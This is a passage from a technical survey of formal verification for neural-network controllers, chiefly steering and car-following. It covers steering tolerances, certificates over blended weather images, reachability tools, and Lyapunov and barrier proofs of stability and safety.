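Wu, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *SDLV*, needed such a tolerance when they adapted DLV, the layer-by-layer search, to a steering network designed by Nvidia. DLV can only compare classes, so they counted an original and an altered image as the same class if the steering angle had not changed much and the network activated the same share of its neurons for both. The search found small image changes that broke these conditions. The share of active neurons tends to rise with the steering angle, but it does not measure whether the car stays on the road.

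A tolerance around one reference angle can also be the wrong requirement. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker et al., 2019) gives the example of an obstacle in the middle of the road. Steering left or right is safe, but the angle halfway between leads straight into it. Lane keeping is simpler because there is normally one good path, and the tolerance can be based on the lane's width.

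### Four networks and a family of blended images

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four small steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They then tried to predict from the weights and a set of stored images whether each network would keep the car in its lane in poor visibility. Each network received a front-camera image five times a second and controlled only the steering, while the car kept a constant speed of 8.94 m/s (20 mph).

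Two of the networks drove on a highway loop and two on an arterial, an urban main road with tighter corners. For each road, the researchers trained one network on clear weather alone and one on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. All four had three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial networks 50,944 and 101,888. Each learned to imitate a larger network that the researchers did not try to verify.

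An L-infinity box large enough to turn a clear image into a night image would also contain countless images that no camera could record. Ghalan and colleagues instead rendered the same view twice, once in clear weather and once with the disturbance, and blended the two:

x(s) = clear + s·(disturbed − clear), for s from 0 to 1.

The perturbation region for each view is then a straight line between two images, so the verifier has one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. The researchers had first tried a mathematical model of fog. Its images looked much like the simulator's, but the network reacted far more strongly to them than to the simulator's images. They also gave up on rain, because its random elements differ from one image to the next.

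A line of blends can hide a failure that neither end reveals. In the running example, treat m as the output of a controller, and let the clear input be (1, 0) and the disturbed input (−1, −1). The output is 1.25 at both ends. In between, x1 + x2 equals 1 − 3s and x1 − x2 equals 1 − s, so

m = ReLU(1 − 3s) − (1 − s) + 1.25,

which falls to 0.583 at s = 1/3. A test of the two ends would find no deviation at all.

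Along a line of inputs, the output of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces that meet at points where a neuron switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that finds all these points, often within seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. The example has only one such point between the ends, so evaluating m at 0, 1/3 and 1 gives its exact range. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Sotoudeh and Thakur found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a range of "weak left" that their sample points had missed.

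Ghalan and colleagues used CROWN instead, which gives a valid but possibly loose range. They divided each line into 16 pieces and bounded each piece separately. With only four pieces, the bound for one test case was 7% above the tolerance. A theorem in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) explains why separate proofs for the two end images would not be enough. A single pass that proves the result for two images with one set of ReLU envelopes also proves it for every blend of them. Two separate passes may use different envelopes, neither of which is valid for the blends.

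The blends differ from milder weather, however. In the usual model of fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If full fog leaves 1% of a distant object's contrast, fog of half the density would leave 10%, but a half-strength blend leaves about 50%. For a nearby object that keeps 81% of its contrast in full fog, the figures are 90% and 90.5%. The blends therefore look like lighter fog close to the car but are much too clear further away. A half-strength night blend shows headlights at half brightness on a road in half daylight. Some of the blends are images that no camera would record, which is the same fault that the researchers find in pixel boxes.

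### From lane width to steering tolerance

The lane is 3.500 m wide and the simulated car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 m wide with its mirrors. A centred car therefore has (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m to spare on each side. The tolerance is the steering error that would use up this distance in a given time:

1. A car with speed v and wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) turns at a rate of about v·e/L when its steering is off by a small angle e, measured in radians.
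2. After a time t, its heading is off by v·e·t/L.
3. Its sideways speed is v times that angle, or v²·e·t/L.
4. Adding up the sideways speed over a time T gives a displacement of y = v²·T²·e/(2L).

With y = 0.668 m, v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, the error is

e = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians,

or 0.84 degrees. The steering limit is 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.0120 of full steering.

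All these numbers except the 1.85 seconds come from the car, the road and the speed setting. Ghalan and colleagues chose that value from the steering error at which cars began to leave their lane on the highway, then used it unchanged on the arterial. They describe it as the time an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane. The formula does not quite fit this description, because after 1.85 seconds with the steering error at the tolerance, the car is at the edge of its lane and still moving outwards at 0.72 m/s. A correction that began then would come too late.

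It is safer to treat 0.0120 as a threshold fitted to one road. The speed, lane width and car were the same on both roads, so the experiments tested this threshold but not the formula behind it. For example, the study did not check whether a car at twice the speed can tolerate only a quarter of the steering error, as the formula implies.

The calculation also assumes that the car is otherwise centred, which leaves the whole 0.668 m for the disturbance. On the arterial, the car drifted up to 0.40 m from the centre in clear weather when steered by the network trained on all four conditions. If fog then pushed it further in the same direction, only 0.27 m would remain, and the tolerance should be about 0.4 times as large.

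### What the verifier certified

At each view, the verifier compares the network's steering for the blended image with its steering for the clear image. The criterion averages these deviations over the lap. A test case gets a certificate if the average stays within ±0.0120 for every choice of strengths, including those that vary from view to view.

The certificate uses the network's own output as the reference, so the "straight ahead" network from the first section would get a perfect certificate. The researchers excluded such networks by first requiring each network to drive safely in every condition used in its training.

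The table gives the car's largest distance from the lane centre in metres, followed by the verifier's result.

| Road and training | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.28, certified | 0.40, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, four conditions | 0.12, certified | 0.11, certified | 0.26, certified | 0.16, certified |
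| Arterial, clear only | 0.42, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, four conditions | 0.40, certified | 0.59, not certified | 0.30, not certified | 0.67, certified |

The four clear-weather certificates are vacuous because they compare each clear image with itself. The certification result matched the driving in ten of the other twelve cases. Five certified cars stayed in their lane, and five cars without a certificate left it. The remaining two cars drove safely without a certificate.

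Six of the ten matches come from the highway, where the researchers had fitted the threshold, so they are weaker evidence than they look. On the arterial, only the certificate for low sun was informative. In low sun, the car reached 0.67 m from the centre, which used its entire margin.

Ghalan and colleagues emphasise how much a single bound covers. The arterial has 133 views, so ten strengths at each would give 10^133 combinations, which they call impossible to drive or to sample. Driving them all is impossible, but the strength at each view is independent of the others, so the worst average is the average of the worst deviations at the individual views. Finding it for all 10^133 combinations would take only 1,330 runs of the network. The verifier adds a guarantee for the strengths between the ten, which takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

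### Failures that the end images miss

The table shows the average steering deviation of the arterial network trained only on clear weather. It gives the deviation as a multiple of the tolerance, with the strength held constant over the whole lap.

| Condition | Deviation at full strength | Strength with the largest deviation | Deviation at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
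| Low sun | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1.87 |

A check of only the end images would have passed both cases, since 0.69 and 0.37 are well within the tolerance, but the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. The researchers attribute this to the larger deviations at intermediate strengths and conclude that the failure lay "between the test cases".

That conclusion holds for the network's output, but it does not explain why the cars left their lane. They did so in full fog and full low sun, where the average deviations were 0.69 and 0.37. Nobody drove at strengths of 0.41 or 0.60, and a large deviation at those strengths cannot push a car out of its lane at full strength. The laps are evidence against the criterion, because a car left its lane while its average deviation was about a third of the tolerance.

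The highway network trained on clear weather appears to be another example. It left its lane under low sun, but the search found no constant strength that took its average outside the tolerance. It failed to get a certificate only because a strength that varied along the road took the average outside.

One possible cause is that, at a fixed strength, an error to the left in one bend can cancel an error to the right in another, although either could take the car out of its lane. This can't happen in the certificate, because the verifier can set the strength, and therefore the deviation, to zero at any view. The certificate is therefore stricter than the averages in the table, which may be why it gave the right warning in all three cases.

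The fog result also depends heavily on the fitted duration. The deviation is 1.01 times the tolerance, and reducing the duration from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring it within the tolerance. The low-sun result depends less on the duration. At 1.5 seconds, which the researchers cite as a typical human reaction time to a surprise, the deviation would still be 1.23 times the tolerance.

### Two safe drives without a certificate

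The arterial network trained on all four conditions kept the car in its lane in fog and at night but received no certificate for either condition. No single strength of either condition took the network's average outside the tolerance. But when the strength could change from view to view, the average reached 1.18 times the tolerance in one direction for fog and 1.21 times in the other direction for night.

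Ghalan and colleagues found actual lists of strengths that produce these averages, so loose bounds did not cause the failures, and no sound verifier could certify the two cases under this criterion.

Some of these lists may not matter for driving. Fog comes in patches, so some variation along the road is realistic. But the worst strength is chosen separately at each view, and the views are only about 14 m apart, so in the night case the light could jump between day and night several times within a hundred metres. Limiting how much the strength can change between neighbouring views would exclude such cases, though the verifier could then no longer treat each view separately.

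These two results also depend on the fitted duration. At 1.5 seconds, the tolerance would be about 1.5 times as large, and both averages would fall to roughly 0.8 of the tolerance. The researchers found that every highway result stays the same over a range of durations that includes 1.5 seconds, but they don't claim this for the arterial.

They suspect that the arterial's tighter corners make fog harder to handle there. They also trained sixteen more networks for the arterial, using eight random seeds for each of two widths, and tested them against a stricter driving standard. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. The network in the table may therefore have been unusually good in fog.

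### Does a small average keep the car in its lane?

Ghalan and colleagues had a good reason to average the errors. They first required the error in every view to be within the tolerance, but this test rejected networks that drove well. It also ranked two test cases in the wrong order, which no other threshold could have fixed. A brief error often does little harm. An error equal to the tolerance moves the car sideways by only 8 mm during a 0.2-second control step. They argue that an error that soon reverses direction cancels out in both the average and the car's path, while a lasting error in one direction shows up in both.

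But the tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, whereas the average covers the whole lap, about 213 seconds on the arterial. The average can therefore stay low despite a dangerous error at one place, if the steering is accurate elsewhere. Suppose the deviation at one of the 133 views is 20 times the tolerance, or 16.8 degrees, and is zero at the others. The average is then 20/133 = 0.15 of the tolerance, so the network is still certified.

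The next view comes eight control steps, or 1.6 seconds, later. If the error lasts until then, the formula used to derive the tolerance gives a displacement of

8.94² × 1.6² × 0.293 / (2 × 3.005) ≈ 10 m.

The formula assumes small angles and somewhat overstates the distance, but on the exact circular path the car still moves 8.6 m to the side. It would cross the edge of its lane after about 0.4 seconds. Even if the steering jumped from straight ahead to full at one view, a change 83 times the tolerance, the average would rise to only 0.63.

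There is no evidence that the certified networks make errors this large, and such errors would probably have shown up in the laps at full strength. But nobody drove laps at intermediate strengths, so the certificate is the only evidence for those. A longer route makes the problem worse, because each added stretch of easy road lowers the average without making the dangerous place safer.

An average over every 1.85-second stretch of road would match the derivation better. To calculate it, the researchers would need a view at every control step instead of every eighth, or about nine views per stretch. At a few minutes per test case, eight times as many views would still be feasible. It is unclear how many of the certificates would still hold.

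The certificate covers only views from recorded positions along the route, so even a better average would leave out the images that a disturbed car sees. Once an error has moved the car half a metre or turned it by a few degrees, the camera records different images, and the network's response to them may bring the car back or push it further out. To cover the missing positions, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, compute a set of images that includes every view from a region of a simulated scene. Proofs about the car's whole trajectory need such sets and a model of how the car moves.

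### Other guarantees for steering from images

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, also worked in CARLA but described the images differently. They trained one network to compress each 80-by-64-pixel image into eight numbers, and a second, the decoder, to turn those numbers back into an image. They grouped the compressed images by steering command and drew a convex region around each group. A verifier then analysed the decoder and the controller as one network with eight inputs instead of 5,120.

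Each property required the steering either to be in the right direction or to stay in a range such as 0.1 to 0.4. Two controllers satisfied all five properties on ordinary images, and each proof took less than a second. When the regions also included images with altered brightness or motion blur, 45 of 50 checks succeeded. One controller already failed the 0.1-to-0.4 property when brightness varied by 20%.

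These properties are much weaker than lane keeping. A controller that barely turns in a sharp bend steers in the right direction but can still leave the lane. The range from 0.1 to 0.4 is 0.3 wide, whereas Ghalan and colleagues allowed an average deviation of only 0.012 in either direction. The proofs cover only images that the decoder can produce, so they apply to camera images only as far as the decoder reproduces them accurately.

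Parameshwaran and Wang also define the groups inconsistently. The text bases them on steering labels from the simulator's autopilot, but the formula uses the controller's own output. If they followed the formula, an image of a right-hand bend would go in the "left" group when the controller steered left, and the check would count that error as correct.

Michelmore and colleagues took the opposite approach and measured lane keeping directly, at the price of a statistical guarantee. They let networks drive a simulated car through a roundabout many times and counted how often it stayed within set boundaries. To estimate a probability to within θ, with a chance of at most γ of being further off, one needs more than

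ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

independent runs. For θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, this comes to 738.

Researchers compared three ways of training networks with uncertain weights. Across several weather conditions, the estimated probabilities of a safe run were 0.77, 0.91 and 0.58, each to within 0.05. The network with the lowest estimate had been perfect in the weather it was trained on, and its estimate was 0.87 before the researchers included rain.

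Each run includes the car's motion and what the camera sees as a result, which the steering bounds leave out. But the estimate applies only to the mix of conditions in the simulation and can't rule out rare failures. Even if all 738 runs were safe, that would only support a probability of at least 0.95 that a run is safe.

Other recent guarantees are also probabilistic. *Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) gives them for image changes too small for a person to notice. *QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) builds a simpler model of how a driving system behaves in one traffic scenario and proves safety properties of that model. These properties then hold for the real driving system with a stated probability.

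### Results from real cameras and vehicles

Proofs exist for images of real roads, but they do not cover the car's path. *PRIMA* (2021) applies a verifier that bounds several neurons together to a steering network with more than 100,000 neurons, using public road images from the company Udacity. When every pixel value could change by up to two of its 255 levels, the certified range of steering angles was 16.5 degrees wide on average. A faster method that bounds each neuron separately gave 19.6 degrees.

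The network's steering angles differed from the recorded ones by an average of 7.4 degrees on unaltered images. For changes of one level, the largest possible error averaged 10.2 degrees, so most of the certified error was present without any disturbance.

Cheng and colleagues also used images from a real road in their proof for Audi's waypoint network. The proof ruled out only steering far to the wrong side in a bend.

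The closest case to a physical test is much smaller. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) built a track from Lego road plates for a JetBot, a small robot car with a camera. They took 385 images and trained a network with 234,136 weights to locate the centre of the track in a 112-by-112-pixel image. The robot's motor commands depend on this point.

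For one image, with pixel values scaled to a standard range, the researchers let each value change by up to 0.001. The verifier's bounds on the horizontal position of the track centre ran from 9 to 107, almost the full width of the image. When they allowed changes of up to 0.01, the bounds ran from 1 to 112, so the proof did not rule out any position. They had also trained a second network with a penalty for unstable outputs. It met the robustness condition far more often during training, but its bounds were no tighter.

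The network may still be stable despite such wide bounds, since the true range may be much narrower. The choice of layers contributed to the difficulty, because several tools could not handle max pooling or the final tanh function. Of four other verifiers the researchers tried, three stopped with an error and one returned "unknown". α,β-CROWN would have needed changes to handle a numerical output instead of a class.

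## When does a robust controller make a stable system?

A robust controller makes a stable system only if its commands push the system back towards its target strongly enough to outweigh the errors that disturbances still cause. A robustness certificate limits those errors, but whether the commands push the system back depends on how the system responds to them. The steering bounds in the previous section did not account for that response.

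### Robustness and stability are independent

Let x be a system's position relative to its target at 0, and let u be the controller's command. Suppose the next state is

1.1x + u.

Without control, this system's distance from the target grows by 10% at every step. The controller u = 0 is perfectly robust, since no change to its input alters its output, but it lets that distance grow 117-fold in 50 steps.

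Now suppose the next state is 3x + u and the controller is u = −3x. This controller has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so it triples any error in its input, but it reaches the target in one step. A controller with a Lipschitz constant below 2 is more robust, but if it outputs zero at the target, its command cancels less than 2|x| of the 3|x|, so the distance from the target grows at every step.

To see how the two properties combine, return to the first system and let the controller read the state with a sensing error e of at most 0.1. With the controller u = −0.6(x + e), the next state is

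1.1x − 0.6(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.6e.

Each step halves the distance to the target, and the sensing error then adds at most 0.06. A state 0.12 away is at most 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12 away after the next step. If the state is farther away than that, each step cuts the excess over 0.12 by at least half, so the state settles within 0.12 of the target wherever it starts.

More generally, suppose that disturbances, by changing the command, move the state by at most δ per step, and that each step of the undisturbed loop multiplies the distance to the target by at most c, where c < 1. The state then settles within δ/(1 − c) of the target. A robustness certificate can provide δ, but c depends on both the controller and the system. The table applies the formula to controllers of the form u = −k(x + e), whose Lipschitz constant is k.

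| k | Factor c per step | δ | State settles within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0 | never settles |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

The controller with k = 0.2 is more than five times as robust as the one with k = 1.1, but the system stays farther from its target. At k = 2 the controller overshoots, and sensing errors can add up over many steps.

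### Computing every state the system can reach

There are two main kinds of proof about closed loops. Reachability analysis covers a finite time, while Lyapunov and barrier conditions cover unlimited time.

Reachability analysis begins with a set of possible starting states. It computes a set that contains every state the system can be in one control step later, then repeats the calculation from that set. This is bound propagation that alternates between the controller and the system. The system is safe for the period covered if none of the sets touches an unsafe region. Physical systems also move between control steps, so a tool has to enclose the states in between, using the differential equations that describe the motion.

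Any overestimate in one set carries over into the next. For example, if the first system uses u = −0.6x with no sensing error and starts between −1 and 1, its next state is 0.5x, and after ten steps it is within 0.001 of the target. A tool that bounds 1.1x and −0.6x separately with intervals gets [−1.1, 1.1] and [−0.6, 0.6], which add up to [−1.7, 1.7]. After ten steps, its range extends to about 202 on either side of zero, even though the system converges quickly.

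Better tools keep track of how the command depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which describe the system's motion by a polynomial plus an error range. Splitting the starting region into smaller boxes also helps, but each box needs its own analysis.

### What reachability tools could prove in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for such tools, the closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table shows how long three tools took to complete a proof on some of these benchmarks.

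| System | State variables | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
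| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 227 s, smaller start region | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA handled the 12-variable drone in half a minute, but it handled the pole on a cart only after the starting region was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of its volume. That controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the bounds too loose. For the docking spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew enormously. The organisers mainly blame the safety rule, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other craft, because it is non-linear in the state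 variables.

Robust training made proofs much easier for the obstacle-avoiding robot. Its second controller was trained on sets of states instead of single states, and CROWN-Reach needed to split the starting region into only 25 boxes, compared with 640 for the ordinary controller. Robustness limits how fast the computed sets grow, but it does not guarantee stability.

Whether a controller succeeds can depend on the loop around the network, as a disagreement between four tools shows. Three of them proved that a controller updating its command every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into a safe range of angles within half a second and keeps it there for the next half-second. The fourth, immrax, can only model controllers that update continuously. Under that assumption the same network failed, although its robustness had not changed. A simulation from one corner of the starting region missed the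 safe range.

Counterexamples also need more care than they do for a network alone, where one run is enough to confirm them. Simulations of continuous motion are approximate, so CORA encloses a failing run in guaranteed bounds before reporting it. The tools used this method to show that a 12-variable airplane model leaves its safe region.

All the networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

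### A small drone with difficult aerodynamics

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried existing tools on a problem from outside the competitions. Their simulated drone, a few centimetres across, glides like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber and steers by shifting its centre of mass. It has six state variables, and its controller has only 11 hidden neurons. The aim was to prove that the drone eventually gets close to a straight downward path and stays close indefinitely.

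No tool could handle both the unlimited time and the aerodynamics, so the researchers split the task. They first analysed the network alone with the verifier Marabou. One property they checked was that the network always commands "pitch down" when the drone is more than a given distance above the path. For the ordinary network, Marabou could prove this only for distances of at least 46. Training for robustness reduced that distance to 30. The corresponding distance below the path was 42 for every network. For comparison, horizontal positions in the training data ranged from about 0.5 to 42. Kessler and colleagues call such wide tolerances useless in real applications.

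They then used CORA to analyse the whole loop over 20 seconds. From every starting state considered, the system ended within 2 of the path with the network trained for robustness, but not with the ordinary network. Robust training may not fully explain the difference, since the two networks could also have differed in how well they had learned the task.

The starting states varied only in height. When the researchers let a second variable vary, the computed sets grew enormously. They had already simplified the equations, divided the range of heights into pieces and used time steps of 0.01 seconds, and some runs still took over eight hours. The network was tiny, so the obstacle was the number of non-linear terms in the aerodynamics.

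### Lyapunov functions

Proving that a system is stable for unlimited time requires a quantity that falls at every step, because there are too many steps to check one by one. This quantity is called a Lyapunov function, and it behaves like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) give the standard definitions in a paper on proving the stability of systems controlled by neural networks. A system is Lyapunov stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that the system always stays within ε of the target if it starts within δ of it. It is asymptotically stable if it also converges to the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which it converges.

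Write g(x) for the state that follows x under the controller. The discrete-time Lyapunov condition, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* states it, concerns a function V and a set S that contains the target and that the system never leaves. It requires that

- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else in S;
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number greater than 0.

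After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it shrinks to zero and the state converges to the target. All of S therefore lies in the region of attraction.

Suppose the motor in the first system can only carry out commands between −1 and 1. The controller is then −0.6x cut off at those limits, which a network with two ReLUs computes exactly:

u = 1 − ReLU(0.6x + 1) + ReLU(0.6x − 1).

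From x = 9 the next state is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, which is closer to the target. From x = 11 it is 12.1 − 1 = 11.1, which is further away. The region of attraction is all states between −10 and 10.

With V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.01, the condition becomes 1.1x − 1 ≤ 0.99x when the motor is at its limit and x is positive. This holds up to x = 9.09, so the certificate covers about 91% of the region of attraction, and a smaller κ would cover more.

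### Checking the condition over a region

The set S usually has a curved boundary, because it contains the states where V is below some level ρ, while verifiers work on boxes. Requiring V to fall throughout a surrounding box would often fail even when the certificate is valid. The tutorial on α,β-CROWN therefore asks the verifier to show that at least one of two statements holds at every x in the box:

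- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside S;
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and g(x) is still in the box.

In the example, the box runs from −12 to 12 and ρ = 9. At x = 11 the function V rises, but the first statement holds. At x = 5 the next state is 4.5, which is below 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the second statement holds. Together, the two statements also show that the system never leaves S.

The verifier treats the controller, the system and V as one function and bounds it as it would a network. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the box into smaller pieces, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once. Near the target, V and its decrease both approach zero, so even slightly loose bounds make the proof fail. Tools therefore allow a small tolerance or leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. The proof then shows that the system gets very close to its target, but not that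 it converges exactly.

The same approach works for bounded disturbances. Suppose a disturbance can raise the next value of V by at most v, so that V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + v. If this inequality holds wherever V(x) ≤ ρ, and ρ is at least v/κ, then a system that starts in that set stays in it. In the sensing-error example, V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.5 and v = 0.06, so v/κ is again 0.12.

V itself can be a neural network, trained together with the controller. The verifier checks the result, so nobody has to trust the training. One training method searches for states that violate the condition and adds them to the training data. Another includes the verifier's bounds in the loss, as in certified training for classifiers. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the tutorial reports that the second method produced a model five times faster to verify.

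Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, show how the cost grows with the number of state variables. They used networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant, which let them calculate bounds on the curvature of V and hence settle larger boxes. They proved that the state ends up near the target despite disturbances. With the smallest networks, checking that V decreases took the following times on one graphics processor:

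| System | State variables | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 13 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h |

Halving the Lipschitz constant of V cut the time for the robot arm to 5.1 hours. The older solver dReal exceeded time limits of 4 to 12 hours on every system with four or more variables. α,β-CROWN, which solved every drone stability problem in VNN-COMP 2026, stopped with numerical or internal errors on every system except the pendulum, but these errors may be faults in the software.

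A system can be stable even when a search for V fails, because the search can miss a suitable function. Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even when the controller is a single neuron. They search for V with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that produces the function and its proof together. The method can describe a ReLU with input z and output y exactly, using the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0, but it requires the system's equations to be polynomials.

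### Barriers and highway driving

Many systems have no target to settle at and only have to avoid danger. For these systems, a barrier function h can be used, which is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. In continuous time, h must never fall faster than α·h, for some fixed positive α. This limit shrinks to zero as the state nears the edge, so h never drops below zero and the system never leaves the safe set.

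In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used the same idea to prove that a car avoids collisions on a single highway lane. They showed that the car never leaves a set of safe states, in which it could still stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

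Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the leader can brake at 8 m/s², and the follower is guaranteed only 5 m/s². The leader needs 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.25 m to stop and the follower needs 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 m, so the gap must exceed 33.75 m. If the follower holds its speed and can't react for another second, it covers 30 m more, so it may hold its speed only if the gap exceeds 63.75 m. With a gap of 50 m, it has to brake.

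Prebet and colleagues proved that a car that always follows such rules never collides with the car ahead, however long the trip. The proof holds even when reaction times and braking power vary within limits. The remaining question is whether the network chooses a permitted action in every safe state. Because this question concerns single decisions, a neural network verifier can answer it without following the car through time.

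The answer was no for both networks the researchers trained. The first was trained in a widely used driving simulator. Verification took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of states in which the network chose a forbidden action. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. The researchers suspect that the training rarely included hard braking by the car ahead.

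They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and made emergency stops common in its training. Although it had no crashes in 1,000 random test runs behind braking cars, verification found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions. Simulations starting in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars. The number of regions can't be compared with the first network's, because the second check included up to five cars.

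The proved rules can also protect a car from an unsafe network. With the first network in control, the car crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs behind braking cars. When a monitor replaced every forbidden action with braking, there were no crashes. All these runs began in states from which braking could prevent a crash.

The simulator did not always match the model. With the agents supplied for the case study, a "brake" command could make the car speed up, because it only lowered a target speed that might still be above the car's current speed. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained their own networks with direct braking. In 221 of the second network's crash scenarios, the car crashed even under full braking. The proof rules this out, but the simulator's coarse time steps made it possible.

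### When the controller sees images

The closed-loop proofs so far assume that the controller receives the state itself, such as positions and speeds. If it receives camera images instead, a proof also needs a model of the images, because no simple equation gives the image that a camera records in a given state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the vision-based case "largely open", and its formal treatment makes explicit that the guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the image model is faithful.

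One approach derives the possible images from the geometry of the scene, as Habeeb and colleagues do for regions of a simulated scene. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that this works well in structured settings such as runways and marked lanes, but struggles elsewhere. The approach assumes that the geometric model includes everything that affects the image.

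Another approach trains a neural network to generate the camera image from the state. Connecting this generator to the controller gives a single network from state to command, so the methods for ordinary closed loops apply. The simplest generators produce exactly one image per state, which makes the analysis easier but ignores changes in light, weather or background. Others represent this variation with extra inputs, called latent variables, and the proof must then cover every value of these variables in a chosen set. The approach assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera might record.

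Bounding the generated images adds looseness at every control step, on top of the looseness from the controller and the motion, which keeps the image models small. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains controllers together with such proofs, but is limited to grayscale images of fairly low resolution and a generator with few latent variables.

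One can also leave out the images and assume a limit on the sensing error, as the example with e ≤ 0.1 did. That makes the closed-loop proof easy, but someone still has to show that the limit holds for every image the camera could record.

A robustness certificate can help with an imperfect generator. Suppose every real image lies within a distance r of a generated one, and the certificate guarantees that the controller's command changes by at most δ within that distance. The generator's error then acts like the bounded disturbance in the first example, and the state settles within δ/(1 − c). However, we can measure r only on images already recorded.

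## What can go wrong although the certificate is valid?

A valid certificate proves that a network's decision stays the same throughout a stated region. Even with a faster or more precise verifier, the decision can be wrong, the region can be badly chosen, and the program that runs in the vehicle may compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

### A steady decision can be the wrong one

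A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust but useless. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses this example to distinguish robustness from reliability. The usual fix is to include the true label in the property being certified, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang do in their definition of local robustness. Certified accuracy applies the same idea to a whole test set by counting a certified input only if the network also classifies it correctly. With ten equally common classes, the "dog" classifier has a certificate for every image but a certified accuracy of 10%.

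The two measures can differ widely for real networks too. Murray reports both for a network trained to distinguish two kinds of particle collision. In exact arithmetic, 82.9% of its 500,000 test inputs had a certificate, but only 62.7% had both a certificate and a correct answer, leaving about a fifth of all inputs with a certified wrong answer. The network was right on 75.6% of the certified inputs, compared with 71.9% of all inputs, so a certificate was only weak evidence of a correct answer.

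Certified accuracy only partly solves the problem because it needs labels. For an unlabelled input, a certificate shows only that nearby inputs get the same answer. Certified accuracy also assumes that the original label remains correct throughout the region.

### The region can include inputs with a different true label

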